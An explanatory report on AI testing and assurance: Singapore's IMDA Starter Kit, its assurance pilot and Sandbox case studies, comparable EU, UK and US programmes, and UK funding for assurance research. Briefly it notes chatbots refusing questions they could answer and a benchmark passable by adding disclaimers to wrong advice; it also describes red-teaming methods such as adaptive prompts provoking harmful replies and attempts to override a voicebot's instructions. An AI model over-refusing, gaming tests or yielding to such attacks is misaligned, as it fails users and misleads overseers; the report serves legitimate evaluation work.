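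A benchmark may not be enough to find rare faults. If a chatbot makes a particular error once in 1,000 summaries, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who suspects the error can look for it directly.

The name of a benchmark can also mislead. The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, offers free software with tests for an earlier draft of the kit, documented in its *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. The "specialised medical advice" test uses 25 prompts to check whether an application gives medical advice without a disclaimer, so a chatbot could get full marks by adding disclaimers to wrong advice.

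### Building test data and scoring the answers

Test data should resemble real use. For an application that handles medical documentation, IMDA recommends realistic clinical notes instead of multiple-choice questions. The hospital would include easy and difficult cases, several specialties, and the abbreviations and spelling mistakes found in its doctors' notes. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases where the stakes are higher. Testers short of data can generate artificial cases from a smaller real set, but a condition missing from the real set may also be missing from the artificial one.

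To score a summary, testers can break it into separate claims and compare them with a reference summary that a doctor has written. IMDA uses two measures:

- Precision = accurate claims in the output ÷ all claims in the output
- Completeness = accurate claims in the output ÷ claims in the reference

Suppose the doctor's summary contains 20 facts, and the chatbot's makes 18 claims, 17 of which match the doctor's. Precision is 17/18, or 94%, and completeness is 17/20, or 85%. Putting a relative's diagnosis in the wrong place lowers precision, while leaving out a penicillin allergy lowers completeness. Without a doctor's summary to compare against, testers can check each claim against the original notes. They also need to measure length, because a chatbot that copied the notes in full would score perfectly on accuracy and completeness.

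Comparing the words in two summaries takes little computation but can miss differences in meaning, because "the patient has chest pain" and "the patient has no chest pain" share most of their words. Another language model can judge meaning better, but it may be inconsistent, score longer answers higher or make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so IMDA recommends that human experts check a sample of its decisions. Testers of GPT-Legal, a tool for summarising Singapore court judgments, measured both wording and meaning, then asked people to review the summaries. Their findings led the developers to highlight passages in the summaries that had weak support in the source.

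To check for bias, testers can change one detail, such as a patient's sex, and see whether the recommended level of care changes without a medical reason. They can also compare error rates between groups. If the chatbot correctly marks 90 of 100 urgent male patients as urgent but only 80 of 100 urgent female patients, it misses twice as many women. Equalising those figures could leave one group with more false alarms. IMDA warns that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the hospital has to choose which errors matter most.

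When a result is poor, testers examine the application's components. Many chatbots retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. If a summary omits a patient's allergy, the retrieval software may have failed to find the right page, or the model may have left out the information on it. Fixing the first fault requires a better search, and fixing the second may require different instructions or another model.

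### What six failures in 200 cases can tell the hospital

Suppose the hospital tests its chatbot on 200 randomly chosen sets of notes, and doctors find a serious error or omission in six of the summaries. The observed failure rate is 6/200, or 3%. Another 200 sets of notes would probably give a slightly different figure, so the hospital also needs a range.

The 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is:

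(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of cases (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is (0.0396 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0192, or about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Whether this is good enough depends on the pass mark:

| Highest failure rate the hospital accepts | Judged by the observed 3% | Judged by the interval |
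|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fail | Fail |
| 2% | Fail | Undecided |
| 5% | Pass | Undecided |
| 7% | Pass | Pass |

IMDA tells each organisation to set its own threshold before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results. An organisation may revise the threshold later if it has evidence and records its reasons. IMDA suggests human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version of the application as starting points. Singapore's government also has a testing service called Litmus, which sends up to 1,600 prompts to public-sector chatbots and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe.

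The 95% figure from Litmus could be far too low for clinical summaries, because Litmus mainly checks whether chatbots resist attempts to draw out unsafe or embarrassing replies. The hospital's chatbot got 97% right, but the interval for its failure rate runs past 5%, so the true rate could be above that limit. If the hospital tested 500 cases and found 15 failures, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would shrink to about 1.8% to 4.9%, all below 5%. The extra cases would settle whether the chatbot meets a 5% limit, but the hospital would still need to judge whether that limit is right for patients.

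The total also doesn't show how serious the failures are. Five summaries might omit the date of a routine appointment and the sixth a penicillin allergy. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, where even infrequent failures are unacceptable. Under such a rule, the missing allergy would stop the launch until the developer had fixed the fault and the hospital had tested again. The failures might also cluster in one ward. If all six came from that ward's 40 sets of notes, its failure rate would be 15% and the other wards' would be zero.

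The interval covers only random variation in which notes the hospital sampled. It doesn't account for doctors who overlook errors, or for a sample that leaves out the night shift. Small tests are weak evidence of safety even when they find no failures. With 50 cases, the Wilson interval for the failure rate would still extend to about 7%.

*Beyond the Checklist*, a company blog post by Gopinath, asked for reference thresholds, such as an acceptable hallucination rate for a medical bot. IMDA has a reasonable case for refusing to set a universal threshold, because a hospital where doctors check every summary can tolerate more errors than one where they don't. But a supplier that chooses its own pass mark has an obvious reason to set it low. Health authorities could publish example thresholds for specific uses and explain the assumptions behind them, including how much checking doctors do.

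### How the Starter Kit changed after consultation

More than 60 companies commented on the draft, which covered four risks. In version 1.0, IMDA added a risk, bias in decision making, and widened the hallucination category to include inaccuracy. It also changed the title from "safety testing" to testing for "safety and reliability".

The recommended tests became more specific to particular uses. The project began with seven baseline tests, according to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world’s first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*. The tools for the draft included MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 17,487 multiple-choice questions in that version. A hospital would learn little about its summaries from such an exam. The list of core benchmarks in version 1.0 omits MMLU and favours tests of local facts, law and harmful content. IMDA decided that no general benchmark was suitable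 for bias or data leakage, because the right test depends on the application.

Some of these changes may have come more from the pilot, the workshops or new research than from the companies' comments. Six of the ten core benchmarks on the new list were still in development when IMDA published it.

### Evidence of use

Anyone can download free guidance without telling the publisher, so its use is hard to measure. Burges Salmon's *AI assurance portfolio of techniques published by CDEI* reports 14 case studies in the Portfolio at launch, and Whittaker's *AI assurance techniques* reports 72 after a later update. *Document type*, an index page on the British government's website, listed 75 in June 2026. This growth shows that organisations were willing to submit case studies, perhaps because an entry is free publicity, but not how many readers used a technique or whether it worked for them.

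Singapore's own programme uses the Starter Kit: AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF sandbox overview* bases its list of risks for participating companies on it. The kit's case studies are evidence that companies can do this kind of testing, but many describe work that helped IMDA write the kit, so those can't count as later uptake.

Other guidance refers to NIST's framework. IMDA aligned the Starter Kit with it, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a table matching the framework to Singapore's older AI Verify checks. A company can use the table to avoid doing the same work twice. The table is evidence of cooperation between governments, but it doesn't show how many companies apply the framework.

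None of this evidence shows whether the guidance has made AI systems safer. DSIT's business survey found low familiarity with red-teaming, but that finding is about awareness of a technique, not use of any guidance document. Contracts that cite a particular document would be stronger evidence, since suppliers would have to act on it. A government could learn still more by giving a manual to some hospitals a few months before others and comparing the errors that reach patients between the two groups.

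### Outdated advice, selective testing and unproven techniques

IMDA published a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026 and on 20 May added practices for systems of several agents and for agents from other suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Starter Kit doesn't yet have a full method for testing agents, but Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was writing one. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, similarly revised its evaluation guide in March 2025 to cover models that handle images as well as text.

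Frequent revision keeps advice useful but makes results harder to compare. Two suppliers may both say they followed the Starter Kit even if one tested for four risks and the other for five. A hospital's contract should specify the version and who pays for new tests when it changes.

Selective use is harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is 5%. A test of 200 random cases would find six or fewer failures, a rate of 3% or lower, about 12% of the time. A supplier that ran three such tests and published only the best would have about a 33% chance of reporting a rate that low. It could truthfully say it had followed the manual in the published test. The hospital can protect itself by asking for the test plan in advance and the results of every run, or by choosing the cases itself.

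Another weakness of catalogues is that they can list a technique without good evidence that it works. Three of the first six sample entries on the Portfolio's index page come from one company, FairNow. They may describe excellent methods, but a reader can't tell from a list of case studies how often a method misses a real fault or raises a false alarm. DSIT could ask contributors to report both rates on a common set of test cases, along with the faults their method missed.

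## Testbeds and sandboxes that pair companies with testers

A testbed is a shared setting, often publicly funded, where companies try out AI systems and ways of testing them. It can connect a hospital that has read a test manual but still needs someone to run the tests with a testing firm that needs real products to practise on.

Singapore has published detailed records of two such programmes. It announced the first, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in February 2025. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, gives the pilot's aims as shaping future standards and helping the market for third-party assurance grow. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the pilot until May. They opened a continuing version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global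 AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### How a company goes through Singapore's Sandbox

IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out who can take part. A hospital could enter its chatbot if it used a large language model and was live or about to go live. The entry would also have to offer IMDA something new to learn from, which in July 2025 could mean an AI agent, an industry missing from the pilot, or testing on a larger scale. Testing firms have to show technical expertise and understand how testing an application differs from testing the model inside it.

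When a hospital joins the AI Verify Foundation's Sandbox, the Foundation introduces it to testers, and the hospital chooses one and negotiates a contract. The tester works on its own systems or the hospital's, because the Sandbox provides no test environment. The Foundation gives each pair three months to finish the tests and write a case study.

IMDA charges nothing for guidance and introductions, but the tester may charge a fee. When the Sandbox opened, IMDA was working towards paying part of that fee for deployers, on conditions that included testing in Singapore.

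Only the hospital and the tester see the results, unless they agree to share them. Their public case study has to describe the application, the risks, the tests, how they separated good results from bad ones, and the hours they spent. It doesn't have to include scores, so another hospital could learn how the tester looked for missing allergies without learning how many were missing.

Regulators may observe testing in Singapore's Sandbox unless the company refuses, but they don't certify the product or promise that it complies with the law. Despite its name, the Sandbox is a testbed for methods. In a regulatory sandbox, a company works with a regulator that may clarify or relax some rules for a time. A hospital would need a testbed to work out how to detect missing allergies, and a regulatory sandbox to find out whether its chatbot is legally a medical device.

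International counts of AI sandboxes are hard to interpret because different kinds of programme share the name. Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) tracked 90 in 39 countries, but a company can't tell from that count which kind of help it would get. *Build & Share*, the final report on a second phase of Zurich's Innovation Sandbox for AI, says the work reduced regulatory uncertainty and supported robotics companies entering the EU market, though this is the programme's own assessment.

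### What 17 deployers and 16 testers did in the pilot

The pilot covered 10 industries, including healthcare, banking and software. About half of the 33 organisations were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, the UK and the US. Testers had to examine the whole application and could not belong to the organisation that built or deployed it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served staff and five served the public. In 12 applications, a person (a "human in the loop") could review the output before anyone acted on it.

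Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy, which included incomplete and inconsistent answers, was the most common choice, at 15 applications by the AI Verify Foundation's count. Unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use, such as those on investment advice, were chosen for nine each. Reputation and unfair bias were chosen for five each, and security and data disclosure for three each. The choices depended heavily on context. A Malaysian customer service company worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities, while a fact-checking service worried that fraudsters would trick it into labelling scams as genuine.

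Off-the-shelf benchmarks were the least common source of test cases:

| Source of test cases | Applications (some used several) |
|---|---|
| Simulations of unusual situations | 10 |
| Data specific to the application | 9 |
| Red-teaming | 7 |
| Off-the-shelf benchmarks | 5 |

Testers used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content and insecure code, but a public benchmark can't show whether a chatbot has correctly answered a question about one company's internal documents. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study of a public health chatbot, similarly found fixed test sets inadequate for real applications.

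The alternative was to make test data, and 13 of the 17 pairs found this difficult. Most used only a few hundred cases. A guest article in the Foundation's report, by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI, claimed that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure that happens 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The number is far too low. If the prompts are independent, the number needed is:

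n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate) = ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only about 63%. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's case for simulating the situations likely to cause rare faults.

Testers relied mainly on human reviewers and language models to score the answers. One method appeared in 13 of the 17 cases and the other in 14, but the report's text and table disagree about which was which. Simple rules, such as checking that a date matches the source, appeared in nine or ten. Most testers checked the language models' verdicts against those of people, as the Starter Kit recommends.

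Even a familiar measure such as "faithfulness" could cause confusion. One version checks whether the source supports each claim in an answer, while another checks only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a chatbot's summary of medical notes included a penicillin allergy that the notes never mentioned, it would fail the first check but could pass the second.

Human experts were needed at every stage to choose the risks, refine the measures, label test data, correct the automated judges and interpret the results. The Foundation found that organisations accepted this in principle but underestimated how much of their experts' time it would take.

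Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Standard Chartered and PwC, who tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, needed far more. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) gives PwC's estimate of about 520 hours for itself and 100 for the bank. Much of the work went into turning the bank's own requirements into tests. The two companies also spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before starting.

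Participants asked for more training and sharing of experience, standards for what to test and how, accreditation of testers, and support for automated testing, including access for smaller organisations. They wanted the standards to ensure that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result.

### Summaries of colonoscopy reports at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and the tissue samples taken during them. The application extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under American guidelines. The hospital already scored the application's summaries with an open-source tool, but it wanted an automatic score reliable enough that staff would not have to check every summary by hand.

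A general summary score can hide a serious mistake because it gives every fact the same weight. A summary with the wrong number of polyps and seven correct facts would score 88%. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a consulting company, therefore tested the two stages separately. The hospital changed its instructions so that the model gave the eight facts in a fixed format, and SoftServe compared them with medical experts' answers. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as rules in code to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts.

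The two teams spent about 30 hours on the work and used roughly 100 anonymised reports. They kept the accuracy figures confidential but published what they learned about the method. The application sometimes extracted a fact wrongly but still made the right recommendation. For example, a patient with many polyps, one of them large, might need an early repeat colonoscopy for either reason, so a mistake about the size would not change the date. A tester who looked only at recommendations would have missed this fault. The tests were also flawed because SoftServe's code left out some unusual cases.

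Extracting the facts one at a time also appeared much more accurate than extracting all eight together. However, the facts extracted one at a time were used as the reference answers, so the comparison was not independent.

The teams concluded that 100 reports could not cover the variety in real ones, and raised the possibility of validating 1,000. If the application had made no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen reports, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate would be 3.7%, compared with 0.4% for 1,000 reports. But experts would have to label the other 900, and they were already too busy to give the project continuing support. The teams also thought an expert had to stay involved after launch, so the hospital did not get the fully automatic check it had hoped for.

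### AskMax, the chatbot at Changi Airport

AskMax is an airport chatbot that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The airport's operator wanted to prevent harmful and false answers, but also worried that the chatbot might refuse questions it could have answered. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested it.

PRISM Eval, from Paris, tried to provoke harmful replies from the chatbot. Its software adapted each attack to the chatbot's previous answers and sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including manipulation, hate and violence. A language model scored the replies from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

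Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated ordinary customers by generating about 100 conversations per topic from the airport's information and running them on a copy of the chatbot. Three automated judges then checked the replies for false claims, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. The judge for false claims split each reply into separate claims and searched the airport's documents for support for each one. Guardrails AI adjusted the judges three or four times before they matched the airport's criteria, and reviewers then checked a sample of the judges' decisions. The team changed its priorities midway when the same patterns kept appearing.

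The developer of the AskMax chatbot took about a week to connect it to PRISM Eval's software. The airport and PRISM Eval also spent about 50 hours each. Partway through, an upgrade to PRISM Eval's platform broke the test scripts.

PRISM Eval could report the average number of steps it took to get a harmful answer from AskMax, the airport's chatbot, but nobody had agreed on how many steps would make such a chatbot safe enough. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with ordinary language models, but this was of limited use because AskMax also has filters and a store of airport documents. The airport had to judge the results by its own expectations, and it did not publish them.

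### The Sandbox from July 2025 to late 2026

By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, a total that includes the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026, and *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) also gives 30 as the total since February 2025. The Sandbox therefore added 13 cases in its first ten months. The Foundation's website still gave a total of 30 on 1 December 2026.

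Changi General Hospital, the software company NCS and the Malaysian company Fourtitude all came back after the pilot, each with a different tester. Their return suggests they found the exercise useful, although they may also have valued the publicity or the free introductions.

A medical school at Nanyang Technological University tested a voicebot that plays a patient so that students can practise taking a history. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how Knovel Engineering tested it and gives some of the findings. Knovel asked the same 29 clinical questions in a warm, a neutral and a curt voice. The tone made no difference to the simulated patient's behaviour, which is a weakness in a product meant to train students in empathy. After the school updated the voicebot, Knovel tested it again. The voicebot had become better at resisting attempts to override its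 instructions, but the updates had also made it less stable when switching between English and Chinese. Knovel could have missed this new fault if it had repeated only the tests that the voicebot had failed.

Savos, a hiring tool, interviews job candidates by chat without a human in the loop. Its tester, Asenion, stopped testing for a risk as soon as one attack succeeded. Otherwise it continued until it could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was no more than 1%. That takes 299 attempts without a failure, if they are independent and drawn from the situations the claim covers. The 1% limit applies only to attacks like the ones Asenion tried, and real attackers won't be restricted to those. AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes the method but gives no pass or fail results. The work took four months, exceeding the Sandbox's three-month limit, partly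 because the developers had not built the tool for outsiders to test.

On 14 October 2026 IMDA published a separate starter kit for AI agents, which draws on the Sandbox and on consultation with more than 20 industry participants (AsiaOne, *No single safeguard is sufficient*, 2026). Testers using the kit examine what an agent does throughout a task, including which tools it uses and whether it respects its permissions. The Foundation accredited its first five testing firms on the same day: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). All five names also appear among the pilot's testers. Singapore has also proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming that builds partly on the Sandbox, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation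 efforts*.

### Programmes in the EU, the UK and the US

| Programme | What a company gets | Role of regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Sandbox | Guidance, an introduction to a tester and possibly part of the fee | May observe if the company agrees |
| EU Testing and Experimentation Facilities | Access to test sites, equipment and specialists | None required |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Supervised development and testing, with a report at the end | Run the sandbox |
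| UK AI Airlock | Help with working out what evidence an AI medical device needs | The medicines regulator runs it |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposed in 2025) | Temporary changes to specified rules | Would supervise each trial |
| NIST's ARIA programme | Tests of its application in scenarios shared with other companies | None, since NIST is not a regulator |

The EU's four Testing and Experimentation Facilities have operated since 2023, covering healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. The Commission and member states share the cost. Unlike Singapore's Sandbox, they offer physical places to test, such as farms and factory lines. A robot that delivers medicines, for example, needs testing in corridors and lifts as well as with prompts. The facilities mainly serve individual customers, so a hospital outside the programme learns less from them than from Singapore's published case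 studies.

The AI Act requires every member state to set up or join at least one regulatory sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but lawmakers have since begun postponing parts of the Act. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the supervising authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. It can also use the authority's final report as evidence that its product complies. Spain started early with a trial sandbox, choosing 12 high-risk systems in 2025, and used the experience to publish guides to the Act's requirements.

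The UK's medicines regulator has run the AI Airlock since 2024. DSIT's AI Growth Lab would go further by letting companies in several sectors test products under temporarily modified rules. DSIT opened a call for evidence on the proposal in October 2025. Its supporters will have to show that particular rules block useful products, because relaxing a rule also removes any protection it gave. The AI Centre for Measurement, at the National Physical Laboratory, works instead on how to measure the properties of AI systems reliably, a problem Singapore's testers faced when they had no agreed scale for their results.

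NIST's ARIA programme, launched in 2024, tests applications at three levels: direct tests of the model, red-teaming, and trials with ordinary users. Its pilot, on which NIST has published a report, used invented tasks, such as discussing a television series without giving away the plot. NIST can compare the applications in a scenario because they all face the same task. In Singapore, each pair of company and tester chose which risks to test and how to measure them, so their results would be hard to compare even if they published them. ARIA's weakness is that a chatbot for discussing television resembles few of the products a hospital might buy. NIST also offers Dioptra, free software in which developers can try out attacks on AI models and defences against them.

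### What testbed results can and cannot show

Companies volunteer for testbeds, so a supplier that expects embarrassing results can stay away. Singapore's requirement that each case add something new makes the group even less typical. If 15 of 17 volunteers care about inaccuracy, it is probably a common concern, but the pilot can't be used to estimate how many AI applications in Singapore are inaccurate.

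None of Singapore's published cases has a control group either. Developers often change their products, so an application might have improved without an outside test. The before-and-after comparison of the voicebot is better evidence than most, but the voicebot's developers knew which problems Knovel had found and could have fixed only those, leaving similar ones in place. Knovel could guard against this by keeping some test cases secret until the second round.

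Confidentiality is a more serious problem, though there are good reasons for it. Few companies would volunteer if a bad score became public, and testers don't want to reveal their best attacks. But in the pilot, even IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the results, so they couldn't tell which methods found the most faults. Participants could share some figures without embarrassing anyone, such as how often automated judges agreed with human experts, which reveals little about the quality of the product.

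The companies that wrote the case studies also have commercial interests. Testers use the Sandbox to find customers, and deployers use it to show that they take testing seriously. PwC and Standard Chartered warned readers in a disclaimer not to rely on their case study for any purpose outside the pilot. A buyer should treat the case studies as descriptions of a method and ask the supplier for the actual results.

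Testbeds could produce much stronger evidence about methods if several firms tested the same application for the same risk. At Changi Airport, the two firms mostly looked for different faults. Suppose instead that two testers independently examine a hospital chatbot. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the faults on the first one's list. If it also found about half of all the faults, there are around 20 in total. The two testers found 16 between them, so about four remain. More probably remain, because both testers will tend to find the easy faults. An organiser could also plant known faults in the chatbot and count how many each tester finds.

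Even then, the hospital would know more about the testers than about how the application would affect its patients. Testers usually examine a single version of the application, with simulated users or old records. Another hospital's notes may contain abbreviations that nobody tested. Most of the pilot's applications also relied on a person to review the output, but the tests concentrated on the software. Whether doctors notice a missing allergy at the end of a night shift depends on their workload and on how the summary looks on the screen. The hospital would have to study doctors using the chatbot on its own wards to find out whether they catch such errors.

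## Public funding for new safety and assurance methods

Testing manuals and testbeds that connect hospitals with testing firms both depend on existing test methods, and many methods for highly capable AI systems are still missing. The UK government's roadmap gives two reasons for this. The market offers weak incentives to invest in new assurance methods, and assurance firms see too little of how developers build their systems. Public funding can help directly with the first problem, but it doesn't oblige developers to give outsiders more access.

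### Who bears the risk and who owns the result

| Form of support | Who loses if the method fails | Who usually owns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the funder, plus the recipient for any share of the cost it covers | The recipient, often with a duty to publish part of it |
| Challenge prize | The entrants | The entrants |
| Shared computing | The funder loses computing time and the researchers lose their own time | The researchers |
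| Open-source tool | Whoever paid for the work | The author, but anyone may use and change the tool |

Prizes may save a funder little compared with grants, even though the funder pays only for success. Suppose a new test costs £300,000 to develop and one attempt in three succeeds. Grants would then cost the funder an average of £900,000 for each working test. A team with a one-in-three chance of winning a prize would also want at least £900,000 on offer before it spent £300,000 of its own money. The main difference is that a losing team must absorb the loss, which a large company can do more easily than a start-up.

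A prize also needs judges who can recognise a good entry, which is difficult for assurance methods because, without an agreed standard, the judges have to decide for themselves what a good test would find. The UK runs a large AI prize, which DSIT's *Manchester Prize successful finalists* (2024) describes as an annual award for AI that serves the public good, but it has relied mainly on grants and contracts for safety and assurance methods.

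### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

DSIT launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023 to find new ways of dealing with bias in AI systems. It offered £400,000 in total and up to £130,000 per project, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT opens AI Fairness Innovation Challenge*. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2024), a London health research centre, reported that assessors chosen by DSIT and Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, considered each proposal's likely impact, novelty and fit with the government's AI principles. Four of 75 submissions received funding, according to The Open University, one of the winners.

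The government has published two funding totals for the competition, which ended in March 2025. The roadmap gives over £500,000, while the final report, DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), gives over £465,000. The difference is probably a separate £37,040 contract that DSIT awarded to King's College London without competitive bidding, recorded in DSIT's *Fairness Innovation Challenge KCL* (2025). Adding it to the lower figure brings the total to just over £502,000.

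King's used its grant to study Foresight, a model on trial for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The team analysed more than 10,000 patient records and found that the model did worse for people with short records, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. It also made too little use of laboratory results and vital signs, and women were underrepresented in its training data. The team redesigned the model and built clinical guidelines into it, and the new version remained accurate for patients with short records. Clinicians at a workshop agreed with it in about 90% of test cases. This is weak evidence that the bias against women has gone, because doctors who overlook cardiac arrest in women would agree with a model that also misses it.

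The Open University examined software that predicts which students need help, and found levels of gender and disability bias that varied by course module. The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive or negative. It found no significant difference between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, but adding a strongly positive statement or a large number could change the model's classification. DSIT nevertheless concluded that all four projects had detected some bias. The FinBERT result is better described as a robustness problem, since anyone could use such additions to mislead investors, whichever country the news was about.

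### Fairground, from proposal to product

The fourth winner, Coefficient Systems, worked with Bays Consulting on software that screens job applications. The team generated CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicant's name, and asked language models to rank them for four jobs, 200 times for each job and model. One model favoured women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job.

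The team compared models using disparate impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a model selects one group by the rate for another. If a model puts women first in 120 of 200 rankings and men first in 80, the ratio of women to men is 1.5. If the figures are reversed for a second job, the ratio is 0.67. The two ratios average about 1.08, so a tester who averaged across jobs could call the model nearly fair when it was biased in both.

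Coefficient turned the method into Fairground, a free toolkit for checking recruitment software, and planned a paid version with monitoring and auditing features. Assurance firms could use either version, but DSIT's report, published nine months after the competition ended, doesn't name any that had. The Turing team reported "early uptake" of its own approaches, also without naming users. The public record therefore contains no example of an independent audit that used Fairground.

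### What happened to the AI Assurance Innovation Fund

In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million fund for new ways of assuring highly capable AI, with a first round due to open in spring 2026. That round doesn't appear to have taken place. Instead, DSIT gave most of the money to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement.

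DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the official contract notice, gives the contract's value as £10.5 million before VAT, or about 95% of the fund. With VAT it comes to £12.6 million, more than the fund's announced size. DSIT signed the contract on 21 January 2026, for work from April 2026 to March 2030. It held no competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

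NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, called it a "central pillar". Both phrases allow for other recipients, but none has been named. In July 2026, OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the £11 million as money the fund would issue. Small assurance firms may still receive some of it through the centre. NPL promised details of "future funding and support opportunities" in *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, its programme for an event on 10 November.

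There is a reasonable case for choosing NPL. A measurement institute has experience building the kind of agreed scale that Singapore's testers lacked, and it has no AI model to sell. It can study how to express the uncertainty in a test score, or whether two laboratories testing the same chatbot get the same result. Four years of funding also suits slow research better than a one-year grant.

However, a single award gives up the main advantage of a competition, which is that several teams try rival methods. The centre also started slowly, and in September 2026 it was still asking assurance firms, developers and buyers which testing problems it should address first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The contract has modest published targets of at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. NPL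 could meet them without any assurance firm adopting one of its methods.

### Innovate UK's benchmarks

In April 2026 Innovate UK opened *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a £4.5 million competition for benchmarks and datasets in health and advanced materials. A business or a research and technology organisation had to lead each project, and the team had to include at least one small or medium-sized firm. Projects had to cost between £500,000 and £750,000 and last no more than a year. The agency estimated that applicants had roughly a 10% chance of success and was due to tell them the outcome on 30 June.

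Firms share the financial risk because they can claim only part of their costs, up to 70% for a small company, 60% for a medium-sized one and 50% for a large one. A small company that spends £400,000 would therefore have to find at least £120,000 itself, and would want to earn it back. Each team must publish a benchmark, with its data and the software to run it, but the rules let it earn money by selling access to a larger dataset.

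Most of these benchmarks will probably measure whether AI is good at tasks such as discovering medicines, rather than whether it is safe. Some could still help an assurance firm, because the health theme includes tools that predict patients' needs. But developers can train their models on a public benchmark, and a high score may then show only that a model was trained on the answers. The larger dataset could supply fresh questions for a hidden test, unless its owner has sold it to the same developers for training. Innovate UK wants the data to support both training and evaluation, so each team will need to withhold some of it from developers.

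### AISI's grants and its free testing software

The largest grant programme of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the Alignment Project, pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by the following February, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers, after which 60 received funding.

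One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. A second grant went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A third pays physicists and computer scientists at Stanford to make the results of training more predictable. All three are attempts to produce methods that developers may use, and auditors may check, some years from now, so an assurance firm couldn't sell any of them as a service next year.

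Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and winners could also receive computing time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants would follow. This change and the missing round of the Innovation Fund make it hard for a university or start-up to hire people in expectation of the next British competition.

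The AI Security Institute (AISI) has two smaller programmes. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting services such as hospitals and financial markets from AI failures. A £5 million Challenge Fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, supports work on misuse and the protection of critical systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to the NIST programme of that name) pays teams to write software with machine-checked security proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the teams work in eight-week cycles and a central red team attacks each result, so the agency can find out early whether a project is failing.

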